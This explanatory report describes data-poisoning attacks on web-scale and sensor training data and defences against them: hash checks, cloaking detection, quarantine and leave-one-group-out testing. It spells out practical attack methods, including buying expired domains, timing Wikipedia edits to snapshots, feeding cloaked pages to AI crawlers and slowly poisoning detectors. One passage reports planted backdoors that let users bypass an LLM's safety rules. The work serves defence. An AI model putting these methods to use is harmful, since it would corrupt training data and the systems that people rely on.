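Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, because storing the pictures costs too much or raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million pictures with a caption for each. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the picture at a listed address, so the developer downloads a different picture from the one the maintainers indexed, still paired with the original caption.

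When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what its old addresses return, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a website. The table shows how much of some collections was on expired domains in 2022, and how much an attacker could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of those domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
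|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 on expired domains. Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on cheap expired domains, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

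Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M for each of ten images they wanted a model to misclassify, and succeeded with six of the ten.

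Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains that had a new owner and changed pictures. In CC-3M they found one, whose buyer answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of its roughly four million domains with changed pictures. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) counts LAION and Wikipedia among real-world poisoning cases. This is misleading if it refers to Carlini and colleagues' work, because they altered neither.

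### What a hash rejects and what it lets through

Dataset maintainers can publish a hash of each picture beside its address, so that a download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. By the 2024 version of the paper, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION lists, had added hashes. Carlini and colleagues also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program, an option to check them. However, three large datasets released after they first published the attack still came without hashes.

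The main drawback of enforcing hashes is lost data. CC-3M listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed because websites resized or compressed them. A developer who enforced the hashes would discard 62 per cent of the pictures still online to prevent an attack that nobody is known to have carried out, so LAION's decision to make the check optional is understandable.

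A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so a check that uses one will accept a resized copy. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose code passes the check. A better compromise might be to keep every exact match and accept a changed picture only if its domain has had the same owner since the maintainers made the list. This would not stop an owner who turns malicious or somebody who breaks into the site.

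Hash checks can't detect poisoning when a crawler fetches a page for the first time, because there is no earlier hash to compare. If an attacker bought the domain and poisoned the page before that first crawl, the crawler will hash the poisoned page, and later checks will only confirm that it hasn't changed. It therefore makes sense to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before signing it on arrival, as NSA and its partners advise.

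### Edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker can get a false sentence from Wikipedia into a training set even though volunteers remove most vandalism quickly. Developers usually train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If the false sentence is there when Wikipedia copies the page, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to appear just before the page is copied.

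The timing is easier to predict than it sounds. The program copies articles in the order of their identification numbers, at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the time at which it starts. An attacker can therefore estimate

copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time last time − start of last snapshot)

If the program reached an article 6 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot and today's began at midnight, it should reach the article at about 6:10. Most of these predictions were right to within about half an hour. Since roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour, an edit made shortly before the predicted time often survives long enough to be included in the snapshot.

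Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. They calculated these shares from 18 months of past edits, without making any edits themselves, and they accept that Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing would prevent an attack on that scale. Those limits would hardly hinder an attacker who targeted only a dozen articles. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

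One remedy is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, the program has a 2.5/24, or about 10 per cent, chance of copying the article during that time. This takes little effort, but an attacker can keep restoring the edit from new accounts or pick an article that few people watch.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors in the meantime. On the English edition, volunteers catch about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. A day's delay matters little for an encyclopedia but would make a weather forecast useless. Accepting corrections from anyone would let an attacker use the delay to delete accurate text.

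Nobody reviews edits to the web as a whole. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many websites. This would exclude anything that appears on only one site, including most local news and original photographs. The sites must also be independent. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. Counting websites alone would make such repetition look like confirmation, so a program should first group sites that share an owner or copy each other's text.

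### Pages that people never receive

A crawler normally sends its name with each page request. OpenAI's training crawler, for instance, uses the name GPTBot. The site's owner can use the name to send the crawler a different page from the one people get, which is called cloaking.

Some site owners show AI systems different content for money. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, Time magazine and the advertising company Mobian began converting the magazine's pages into formats for AI systems in June 2026, and added advertisements that ordinary visitors do not receive. The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the finding. Digiday reported that Time's advertisements begin with a "sponsored content" label naming the client, so a developer could at least search for the label.

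Others want to deter scraping. In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced AI Labyrinth, which traps misbehaving crawlers in decoy pages. The owner of a personal site argues in *webmaster it s time to serve slop to ai crawlers* for feeding crawlers junk text, partly because it might damage the models trained on it, which makes this poisoning in the strict sense. In October 2025, the security firm SPLX reported that OpenAI's Atlas browser had accepted a page shown only to AI programs as genuine. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) cites this case along with reports of a defamatory biography served only to AI programs.

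A simple way to detect cloaking is to fetch a page once as the crawler and once as an ordinary browser, then compare the two copies. However, rotating headlines and changing advertisements often make the copies differ even when the site treats all visitors alike. When Chen and colleagues compared two copies sent to the same browser, this method still flagged 7.2 per cent of sites.

Their full method measures how much each page changes by itself. A program fetches the page as the browser Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order, then as Chrome again. It measures the distance between two copies as 1 minus the share of five-word sequences they have in common, and computes

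score = (crawler copy's distance from the nearer Chrome copy) − (distance between the two Chrome copies)

Suppose the two Chrome copies of a news page are 0.10 apart because the headlines moved. A crawler copy at 0.12 scores the difference, 0.02, which is below the study's usual threshold of 0.05. If the owner has replaced a third of the article, the crawler copy might be at 0.40 and score 0.30. A 60-word advertisement added to a 3,000-word article would barely change this score, so the program separately counts words in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy.

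To measure false alarms, the program fetches the page as Chrome a third time, at a random moment among the other requests. Any difference it flags in this copy is a false alarm, which happened on 0.9 per cent of sites with the thresholds that Chen and colleagues chose. They also built 1,480 test pages, most of which sent altered text only to AI crawlers, and the program found 97 per cent of the alterations. With only one Chrome copy for comparison, or without the subtraction, it would have found 77 per cent at a similar false alarm rate.

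In October 2026 they ran the program on 4,705 of the most popular websites. The table shows how sites treated different names sent from the same university network.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox (an ordinary browser) | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research crawler | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
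| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 25.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the changes were harmless, such as a simpler layout for any program that isn't a browser. After reading the suspicious passages by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites with text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser copy. Three dealt with software documentation. The fourth was a major news publisher whose pages for AI crawlers carried a bank's sponsored text, which matches the reports about Time.

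For a training set, the refusals probably matter more than the cloaking. About 28 per cent of news sites refused the training crawlers, while 18 per cent refused a program that identified itself as Google's search crawler. A training crawler would therefore collect a smaller share of news than the popular web contains, even without an attacker. If the crawler doesn't check the response code, it may also store thousands of copies of an access-denied notice. The auditor should count refusals by type of site and compare the counts from one crawl to the next.

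### What to vary between fetches

A site's owner can also react to the software making the request and the network it comes from, so a test that changes several of these at once can't identify the cause. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, describes getting this wrong. Its first test of Time's site used a program called curl, and the site refused requests that used the name GPTBot or two other AI names. The blogger had already written an explanation of Time's strategy before sending the same names from a Python program and getting back pages with advertisements.

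| What changes between the two fetches | What a repeated difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The page changes by itself |
| Only the stated name | The owner treats this crawler differently |
| Only the software | The site recognises programs that aren't full browsers |
| Only the network | The site distrusts that network, or adapts pages to the region |

Chen and colleagues sent requests from a university, a home connection and an Australian data centre. None of these belongs to the AI companies, which matters because many sites check whether a request that claims to come from a company's crawler was sent from that company's published addresses. When the researchers asked Anthropic's genuine page-fetching service for 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77 per cent of them. A site owner could also send false text only to the genuine crawler, and an outsider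 would never receive it. A developer who runs a crawler should therefore fetch each page as the crawler from its real addresses and as a browser from an unrelated network, then compare the results.

Checking each page takes 18 requests and about a minute, which is impractical for billions of pages. A random sample is enough to find common practices but not rare ones. If 4 sites in 4,705 send special text to AI systems, an auditor needs to sample about 3,500 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. It makes sense to begin with the sites that supply the most text.

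Comparing the copies of a page that different visitors receive also misses text that everyone gets. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages contained phrases directed at AI systems, and 76 of those sites sent the same phrases to everyone.

### Checks on a recurring feed

A feed like the regulator's hourly weather data is easier to check than a web crawl because every batch should resemble the previous ones. The usual checks are simple, and a program can run them all before anyone uses the batch. The limits below are invented.

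| Check | Rule for the weather feed | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema (the columns and the type of value in each) | Eight named columns, with numbers for temperature and wind | A missing column shifts wind speeds into the temperature column |
| Units | A field names the unit, and the values fit it | The service switches from metres per second to knots |
| Volume | One row for each of 300 factories | The transfer stops halfway |
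| Freshness | The newest measurement is less than two hours old | The service sends yesterday's file again |
| Missing values | No more than 2% blank, 0 or −1 | A network failure leaves blanks |

A program can put a new timestamp on an old measurement, so the auditor should check whether the values repeat as well as whether the timestamps are recent.

Failures in an automated feed rarely stop a program, so they often go unnoticed until a model starts giving poor answers. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) cites a case at Google in which the unit of a field for the age of web pages changed from days to hours. A 30-day-old page then had a recorded age of 720, and the search-ranking system kept using the number.

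Writing limits by hand for hundreds of columns is slow, and people often guess them badly. Tu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a system that learns the limits from past batches:

1. For each past batch, it computes statistics for a column, such as the row count, the average and the share of values that aren't missing.
2. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each statistic over those batches, and tries limits at various distances β on either side of μ.
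3. It calculates the highest false alarm rate that each pair of limits could have.
4. It damages copies of the data in 60 ways, for instance by blanking some values or multiplying them by ten, and records which limits catch which damage.
5. It keeps adding the limits that catch the most new damage for the least risk of false alarms, until the total risk reaches a target set by the engineers.

The third step relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

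false alarm rate ≤ (σ/β)²

If 90 per cent of values are normally present, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, limits of 85 and 95 per cent give a false alarm rate of at most (1/5)², or 4 per cent. For averages and counts, which tend to follow a normal distribution, the system uses a formula that gives a much tighter bound.

Tu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production data, each with 60 consecutive batches. In 60,000 tests on real batches, the false alarm rate stayed below every target they set. They assumed these batches were sound. A manual check of 100 columns found no problems, so it is unlikely that more than about 3 per cent of the columns had any. The system worked best with 28 days of history but did nearly as well with 7.

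It also had the best combination of few false alarms and many detections among more than 20 methods. Google's and Amazon's validation tools, run with their recommended settings, raised few false alarms but missed many errors. The evidence on detections is less convincing than the evidence on false alarms. Tu and colleagues had few records of real failures, so they damaged batches artificially or replaced them with similar columns from elsewhere in the company, some of them so similar that no method could have told them apart. The results allow a fair comparison of the methods, but they don't predict what share of real failures a company would catch.

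The target false-alarm rate has to be very low because the test is repeated over many columns. At 0.1 per cent per column, an hourly feed with 200 columns could still produce almost five false alarms a day.

### A switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit

Suppose the weather service changes its software one night and starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit. The column still contains numbers, no rows are missing, and nobody has updated the unit field. At one factory, daily average temperatures over the past 30 days had a mean of 12°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. A day that averages 12°C now arrives as 53.6.

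The regulator wants a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Under Chebyshev's inequality, that requires limits almost 32 standard deviations from the mean, at about −83 and 107, so the batch, at 53.6, would pass. Under the formula for normal distributions, 3.29 standard deviations are enough, which puts the limits at 2.1 and 21.9, and the batch fails.

The table compares these learned limits with a fixed rule a programmer might write, which accepts any average between −40 and 50. The January limits assume a mean of −8°C and a standard deviation of 4.

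| Day | True average | Average in the feed | Fixed rule | Learned limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary April day | 12°C | 53.6 | Alarm | Alarm (2.1 to 21.9) |
| Cool April day | 9°C | 48.2 | Pass | Alarm (2.1 to 21.9) |
| Very cold January day | −20°C | −4.0 | Pass | Pass (−21.2 to 5.2) |

Celsius and Fahrenheit meet at −40 degrees, so mistaking one for the other is hardest to notice in extreme cold. Tu and colleagues tested only unit changes that multiplied values by 10, 100 or 1,000, most of which would be easier to catch.

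The check has to run separately for each source. If only one of the 300 weather stations switched to Fahrenheit, the overall average would rise by just 0.14 degrees. Rejected batches also have to stay out of the history. Some programs allow for the seasons by comparing each day with the day before, as Tu and colleagues' system does when a series has a trend. If the first Fahrenheit day enters the history, the second will look normal beside it, and the program will raise only one alarm.

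Comparing the feed with a second weather service would show that the feed had switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the second service reports 5, 12 and 15 degrees on days when the feed reports 41, 53.6 and 59, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1.8 and an intercept of 32, which matches the conversion formula. The regulator can then convert the values back and keep the data.

### An attacker who stays within every limit

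Suppose a factory's manager can alter the weather feed on its way to the regulator, and wants the model to learn that the factory does not affect the town's air. One day, the wind blows from the factory towards the town's monitoring station for 6 hours, and the station reads 80 micrograms per cubic metre during those hours. It reads 30 during the other 18. The manager swaps the wind directions recorded for the 6 hours of high readings with those recorded for 6 of the other hours.

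| | Hours with wind from the factory | Average reading in those hours | Average in the other 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 6 | 80 | 30 |
| After the swap | 6 | 30 | 47 |

The wind column contains the same 24 values as before, in a different order. Its row count, average, range and distribution are unchanged, so the feed still passes every check the previous sections applied to it, however strict the limits. A model trained on many such days would learn that the town's air is cleaner when the wind blows from the factory.

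Tests that use several columns together could detect a change in the relation between wind and pollution, if the regulator had sound data from before the manager started swapping. If that was the first day, these tests would find no change. A second weather service's records would differ from the feed in 12 of the 24 hours, whenever the swapping began. The weather service could also sign each record, so that the manager could not move a wind direction to another hour without breaking the signature.

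### Records with known contents

When the source can't sign its records, the auditor can ask it to include a few test records whose contents the auditor knows. For example, the weather service could add three invented stations to the feed, with values that it and the auditor both generate from a shared secret number. The regulator's system handles the test records like any others, and the auditor checks whether they arrive complete and correct. A program removes them before training.

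Test records are most useful where legitimate processing also changes the data. A hash no longer matches once a program rounds a number or converts a unit, but the auditor can still work out what a test record should look like afterwards. A test temperature of 20.0°C that comes out as 68.0 indicates a switch to Fahrenheit. A test record that disappears because its value is unusually high reveals a filter, like the one that drops above-range particle readings from India's monitoring data.

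Ordinary records sometimes get lost, so a missing test record doesn't prove interference. If the system normally loses 2 per cent of records, the auditor should expect to lose about one test record in 50. Losing eight of 50 would happen by chance only about once in 150,000 trials, so the auditor should then look for the cause.

How much the test records reveal depends on which records the attacker alters. If the attacker picks records at random, the arithmetic is the same as for random checks of labels, and 300 test records will probably expose someone who alters 1 per cent of the feed. But if a manager changes only the rows for one factory, test records from an invented station elsewhere will miss it. The test records should therefore resemble the rows an attacker would want to change, and few people should know which they are. They also can't reveal tampering that happens before the point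 where they enter the feed, such as someone heating a thermometer.

For a web crawl, the auditor can publish ordinary-looking pages on several websites, add their addresses to the crawl, and compare the stored copies with the originals. The auditor's servers will also log each visit, as Carlini and colleagues' servers did on the domains they bought. If the log shows that the crawler collected a page that is missing from the dataset, the page was lost after the visit. If the log shows no visit, either the crawler never reached the site or something between the crawler and the site answered in the site's place.

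## How can suspect data be kept out of training?

Quarantine holds new data apart from the training set until the checks are finished. This gives the auditor time to notice problems, such as a missing test record or a column that switches to Fahrenheit, before the training program reads the batch.

### Release, reject or escalate

The regulator could treat each day's data from each factory as one batch and put it in a store that the training program has no permission to read. When the checks finish, a fixed rule or a named person decides what happens to the batch. The rules below are invented.

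| Result of the checks | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Everything passes and the waiting period is over | Release | A program |
| A signature fails, or half the rows are missing | Reject, and ask for the batch again | A program |
| A shift in the readings, with a change notice that explains it | Release, with a correction if needed | The data manager |
| A shift in the readings that nobody can explain | Escalate: send a technician and keep the batch waiting | The chief auditor |

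*CASTLE* (2026), a paper on training a search engine with artificial queries, describes a simple working system for keeping suspect data out of training. Each day, a program compares the lengths of the new queries with those of an earlier set and quarantines the batch for manual review if they differ too much. It also quarantines a batch when a second model relabels a random sample and disagrees with too many of the original labels.

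Some checks flag a problem but let the data through. The practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how prototype models become working systems, also use fail-safe checks, which stop the whole pipeline until somebody fixes the problem. Holding one factory's batch is less disruptive than stopping everything, since the other 299 factories' batches can go ahead.

Anyone who releases a quarantined batch should have to address the specific finding that stopped it. *Arya Forge* (2026), a system for approving financial training data, does not clear a sensitive-data warning just because someone ticks a box saying a human has reviewed the record. It also keeps a record blocked if it doesn't recognise the reason for the quarantine. Without rules like these, a tired reviewer can empty the queue by approving everything in it.

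The waiting period should depend on the slowest check. The cumulative sum took about ten days to detect the factory's fall from 60 to 50, so a one-day quarantine would release nine days of false readings before the alarm. If the regulator retrains its model monthly, it loses little by waiting a fortnight, and it can still use this morning's readings for today's pollution warnings. But a 4 per cent cheat takes months to detect, which is longer than any practical wait. The regulator therefore also needs a way to recall data after release, which means keeping the batch number on every row.

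### Ten compromised batches, 109 alarms

Suppose the regulator receives 10,000 batches, of which 10 are compromised. A test catches 95 per cent of the compromised batches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. It raises

10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9.5 + 99.9 ≈ 109 alarms

Fewer than 10 of these alarms are real, although nothing is wrong with the test. Sound batches so outnumber compromised ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms in a row will find it hard to take the eleventh alarm seriously.

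The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether anybody is cheating. If all 10,000 batches were sound, the test would still raise about 100 alarms, and chance would often move that number up or down by 10.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the regulator runs it only on the 109 flagged batches. About 9 of the compromised batches and only one of the sound ones would fail again.

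| Rule for holding a batch | Compromised batches caught | Sound batches held | Share of held batches that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails the first check | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| It fails both checks, which err independently | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| It fails both checks, but half the first check's false alarms recur | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| It fails either check | 10.0 | 199 | 5% |

The regulator might get the results in the third row by running two statistical tests on the same file, because a day of heavy smoke would trigger both. A portable analyser at the chimney is more likely to err independently of a statistical test. It is also expensive, so it makes sense to run one statistical test on every batch and send a technician only to the batches it flags, which takes 109 visits instead of 10,000.

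Holding only batches that fail both checks also lets through one in every 20 compromised batches that the first check catches. For a supplier with a history of fraud, the regulator might prefer to hold any batch that fails either check and accept the extra work.

### Training with and without each device

Another way to judge suspect data is to see how they affect a model. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for almost the same situation as the running example. A regulator trains a model on data from sensors around factories, and a factory manager wants to hide the harm that one of the factory's chemicals does. On days when the town's air is clean, the manager releases the chemical beside a sensor. The sensor works correctly and signs a true reading, but the model learns that the chemical is unrelated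 to bad air.

The method relies on provenance that nobody can alter, such as signed device records. It also needs some trusted data, for instance from sensors that the regulator has watched in person. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the untrusted rows into groups that one adversary would probably control together, such as all the rows from one device or one factory.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
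3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the group does better by more than a threshold, remove the group.
5. Repeat for every other group.

To set the threshold, the program measures how much accuracy changes when it leaves out data that are known to be sound. It takes one group's worth of rows from the trusted set, puts them in place of a random group's worth of untrusted rows, and trains with and without them. It tests both models on the trusted rows that remain. Baracaldo and colleagues repeated this 20 times and used

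gain = accuracy without the group − accuracy with it

threshold = average gain for sound groups + one standard deviation

Suppose leaving out sound data changes accuracy by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The threshold is then 0.5 points. If the regulator's model scores 91 per cent with factory 41 and 93.5 per cent without it, the gain is 2.5 points, so the program removes the factory's data.

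One standard deviation is a loose threshold. If the gains follow a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of honest groups will exceed it by chance. That is one or two of ten devices, but 48 of 300 factories. Three standard deviations would reduce the 48 to fewer than one, but would miss weaker poison. Twenty trials are also too few to estimate such rare gains well.

When data comes from 300 factories, removing any one factory's group of data may hardly change the model. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing 10 to 20 groups at random, training on them with and without the suspect group, and averaging the results over several random choices. The suspect group then makes up perhaps a tenth of the training data, so its effect is easier to measure.

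### How much trusted data it takes

In the main experiment, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 clean points and two dishonest ones supplied 200 poisoned points. Each point had only two features and belonged to one of two classes. The method needed about 100 trusted points to do better than no defence. With about 380, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained with all the poisoned points removed.

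The first figure probably follows from the experiment's design. Each device supplied 100 points, so setting the threshold took 100 trusted points, which left none for testing if there were only 100. In another experiment, on pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 4, each device supplied about ten pictures, and the method helped a lot with only 90 trusted ones. A regulator should therefore plan for several times as many trusted rows as one group contains. If a group is a factory's 720 hourly readings for April, the regulator would need several months of supervised measurements.

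With 300 trusted points, the method still improved the model when seven of ten devices were compromised. It also did better in nearly every test than an older method that evaluates data points one at a time, presumably because a single bad point has too small an effect to measure. Testing each device's data as a group is also faster, because it requires training two models per device instead of two per point.

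Baracaldo and colleagues also tried the method without trusted data. The program splits each group at random into a part for training and a part for testing. When it judges a device, it also leaves that device's points out of the test, so the device's data isn't used to judge itself. This improved the model when less than 25 per cent of the data was poisoned, but at 25 per cent or more it did no better than no defence.

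### Two devices that cover for each other

When no trusted data is available, one compromised device can protect another. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with a model that sorts points on a line into two classes. The correct boundary is at 0, with class 0 below it and class 1 above.

Device A adds points at 5 and device B adds points at 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Together they move the model's boundary from 0 to 4.54. The program then tests A by removing its points, which moves the boundary back towards 0. This improves the model, but B's points are now on the other side of the boundary, where the model correctly labels them 1. Because B labelled them 0, the test counts them as errors. Measured accuracy falls from 89 to 78 per cent, so A appears useful and the program keeps its data.

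B can also do the reverse and place its points so that removing an *honest* device seems to improve the model.

However, no other device hides B's poison, so the program finds it and removes B. Since removing B also removes A's protection, the proposed remedy is to test every device again after each removal, including devices removed earlier.

The number of comparisons can rise from about k to about k², where k is the number of devices. For 300 factories, that means up to 90,000 comparisons instead of 300. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with the devices whose points lie closest to the model's boundary, because colluding devices have to put their points there. They tested the re-check on only two colluding devices. A larger group might arrange its data so that every member has another to protect it, and then the first removal would never happen.

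### Poison that leaves the average alone

All these experiments used small, simulated groups of devices and simple models that train in seconds. Training a large language model twice for every supplier would be far too expensive. A developer could run the test on a much smaller model, but poisoned data may affect it differently from the large one.

The method also compares average accuracy, which a targeted attack may hardly change. Suppose a factory's false data affect only the model's predictions for that factory at night, and 1 in 1,000 of the trusted rows are of this kind. Even if the model gets all of those rows wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

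Language models have a similar weakness. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. A model with a backdoor would score normally on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test doesn't contain the trigger.

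An auditor who can guess what an adversary wants can test for it separately, for instance by comparing the two models on night-time rows from each factory. This multiplies the number of tests and therefore the number of false alarms.

A sound group can also fail the test. If one factory burns an unusual fuel and the trusted data contain no factory like it, removing its rows may improve the score on the trusted data while making the model worse at recognising that fuel. An auditor should therefore review a group that fails before deciding whether to discard it.

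*Countermeasures against Data Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs* (Maisuria, 2024), a master's thesis, describes a later, related method that works during training. It compares the adjustments the model would make with and without each group of sensors. Sensors gain suspicion points when their data push the model in an unusual direction, and the method flags them once their points cross a limit. In a test with 13 sensors and controls from a water-treatment plant, it flagged the compromised sensors but made training slow.

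### Detectors that learn from bad data

Many quarantine checks learn what is normal from past data. If that data contains an attack, they learn to treat the attack as normal.

In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much damage this does. They used records from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research, where researchers had staged attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal records after contaminating them in one of three ways:

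- **Random injection** adds attack records, chosen at random, as if they were normal.
- **Targeted injection** adds the attack records that most resemble the average normal record.
- **Noise** slightly changes some of the normal records.

The number of added or changed records ranged from 1 to 10 per cent of the clean training data. The score in the table is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attack records found):

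F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table leaves out two detectors, whose largest losses were 0.13 and 0.18.

| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network reconstructs a run of 30 records badly | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | It has more empty space around it than its neighbours have | 0.88 | 0.66 |
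| Angle-based detection | Its neighbours all lie in similar directions | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | A neural network reconstructs the single record badly | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | It is far from the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | It lies outside a boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | It breaks the main patterns that link the sensors | 0.81 | 0.05 |
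| Histograms | Its values are rare in their own columns | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Most of the detectors that did best when trained on clean data did worst when trained on contaminated data. Randomly injecting 1 per cent contamination cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to 0.34. This detector needs only five similar records in its training data to classify an attack as normal, even if the data also contains thousands of normal records. PCA and histograms summarise the whole training set, so a few bad records hardly affect them. The isolation forest scored no worse with contamination, but it missed 42 per cent of attack records even when trained on clean data.

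For most of the detectors, the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from accidental contamination. Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so one second of an attack could end up in the training data and the next second in the test data. A detector whose training data contained old attacks might do better against a new one. However, the researchers always used clean data to set the alarm thresholds, which made the detectors' task easier.

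Noise did little harm, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one low level of it. They also did not test an attacker who designs false records to defeat a particular detector.

That matters for PCA, which looks safe in the table. A detector that tolerates accidental errors may still fail when someone chooses the bad records to defeat it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a PCA detector that watched traffic on a computer network. With clean training data, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. When the attacker spent a week adding well-chosen junk traffic, which increased traffic on the affected links by about 10 per cent, the detector missed 24 per cent.

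### Slow attacks on a detector that keeps learning

Detectors need retraining because factories, weather and networks change. Rubinstein and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit the retraining by adding junk data gradually, which they call the boiling frog strategy. When the junk increased by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, half of the later attacks escaped detection.

The amount of false data an attacker needs depends heavily on how the detector forgets. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector that stores the average of past data and flags anything further than a distance r from it. The attacker keeps adding points right at the edge of what the detector accepts, which pulls the average towards the attack. Let n be the number of past points at the start, i the number of false points, and D how far the average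 has moved, in units of r. If the attacker supplies all the new data, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all past data

D = i/n if it keeps only n points, for example by dropping the oldest

With 1,000 past points, moving the average by 3r takes at least 19,000 false points if the detector keeps all its data, but only 3,000 if it doesn't. Moving it by 5r takes about 147,000 and 5,000, respectively. Keeping everything is much safer because each new point moves the average less than the one before, but this also means the detector almost stops adapting to legitimate changes.

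Limiting the attacker's share of the new data works better. If that share is v and the rest of the data stay the same, the average settles on a displacement of

D = v / (1 − v)

however long the attack lasts. A 10 per cent share moves the average by only 0.11r, while a 50 per cent share moves it by r. This is an argument for learning "normal" from many factories together. A manager supplies all the data for a detector trained on one factory, but one part in 300 for a shared detector. The shared detector will be less sensitive to what is unusual at each factory, so the regulator might run both. Kloft and Laskov also show that it helps to stop learning when false alarms rise, because dragging the average away from honest data makes the detector flag some of it.

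Poisoned data can still get into training when a quarantine releases only data that raised no alarm. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on a simulated chemical plant whose detector was retrained only on such data. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, a neural network that monitored it. After between 4 and 11 rounds of false readings, each small enough to raise no alarm, the detector missed three of four attacks that shut down the plant. In the fourth, it raised an alarm just before the shutdown, too late to help.

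The attack was still hard to carry out. The plant's controllers reacted to the false readings, which could expose the attacker or shut the plant down early. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) also found that the attacker often needed more false data than the original training set contained, which gives people a long time to notice. An earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), had concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than models for images or malware do.

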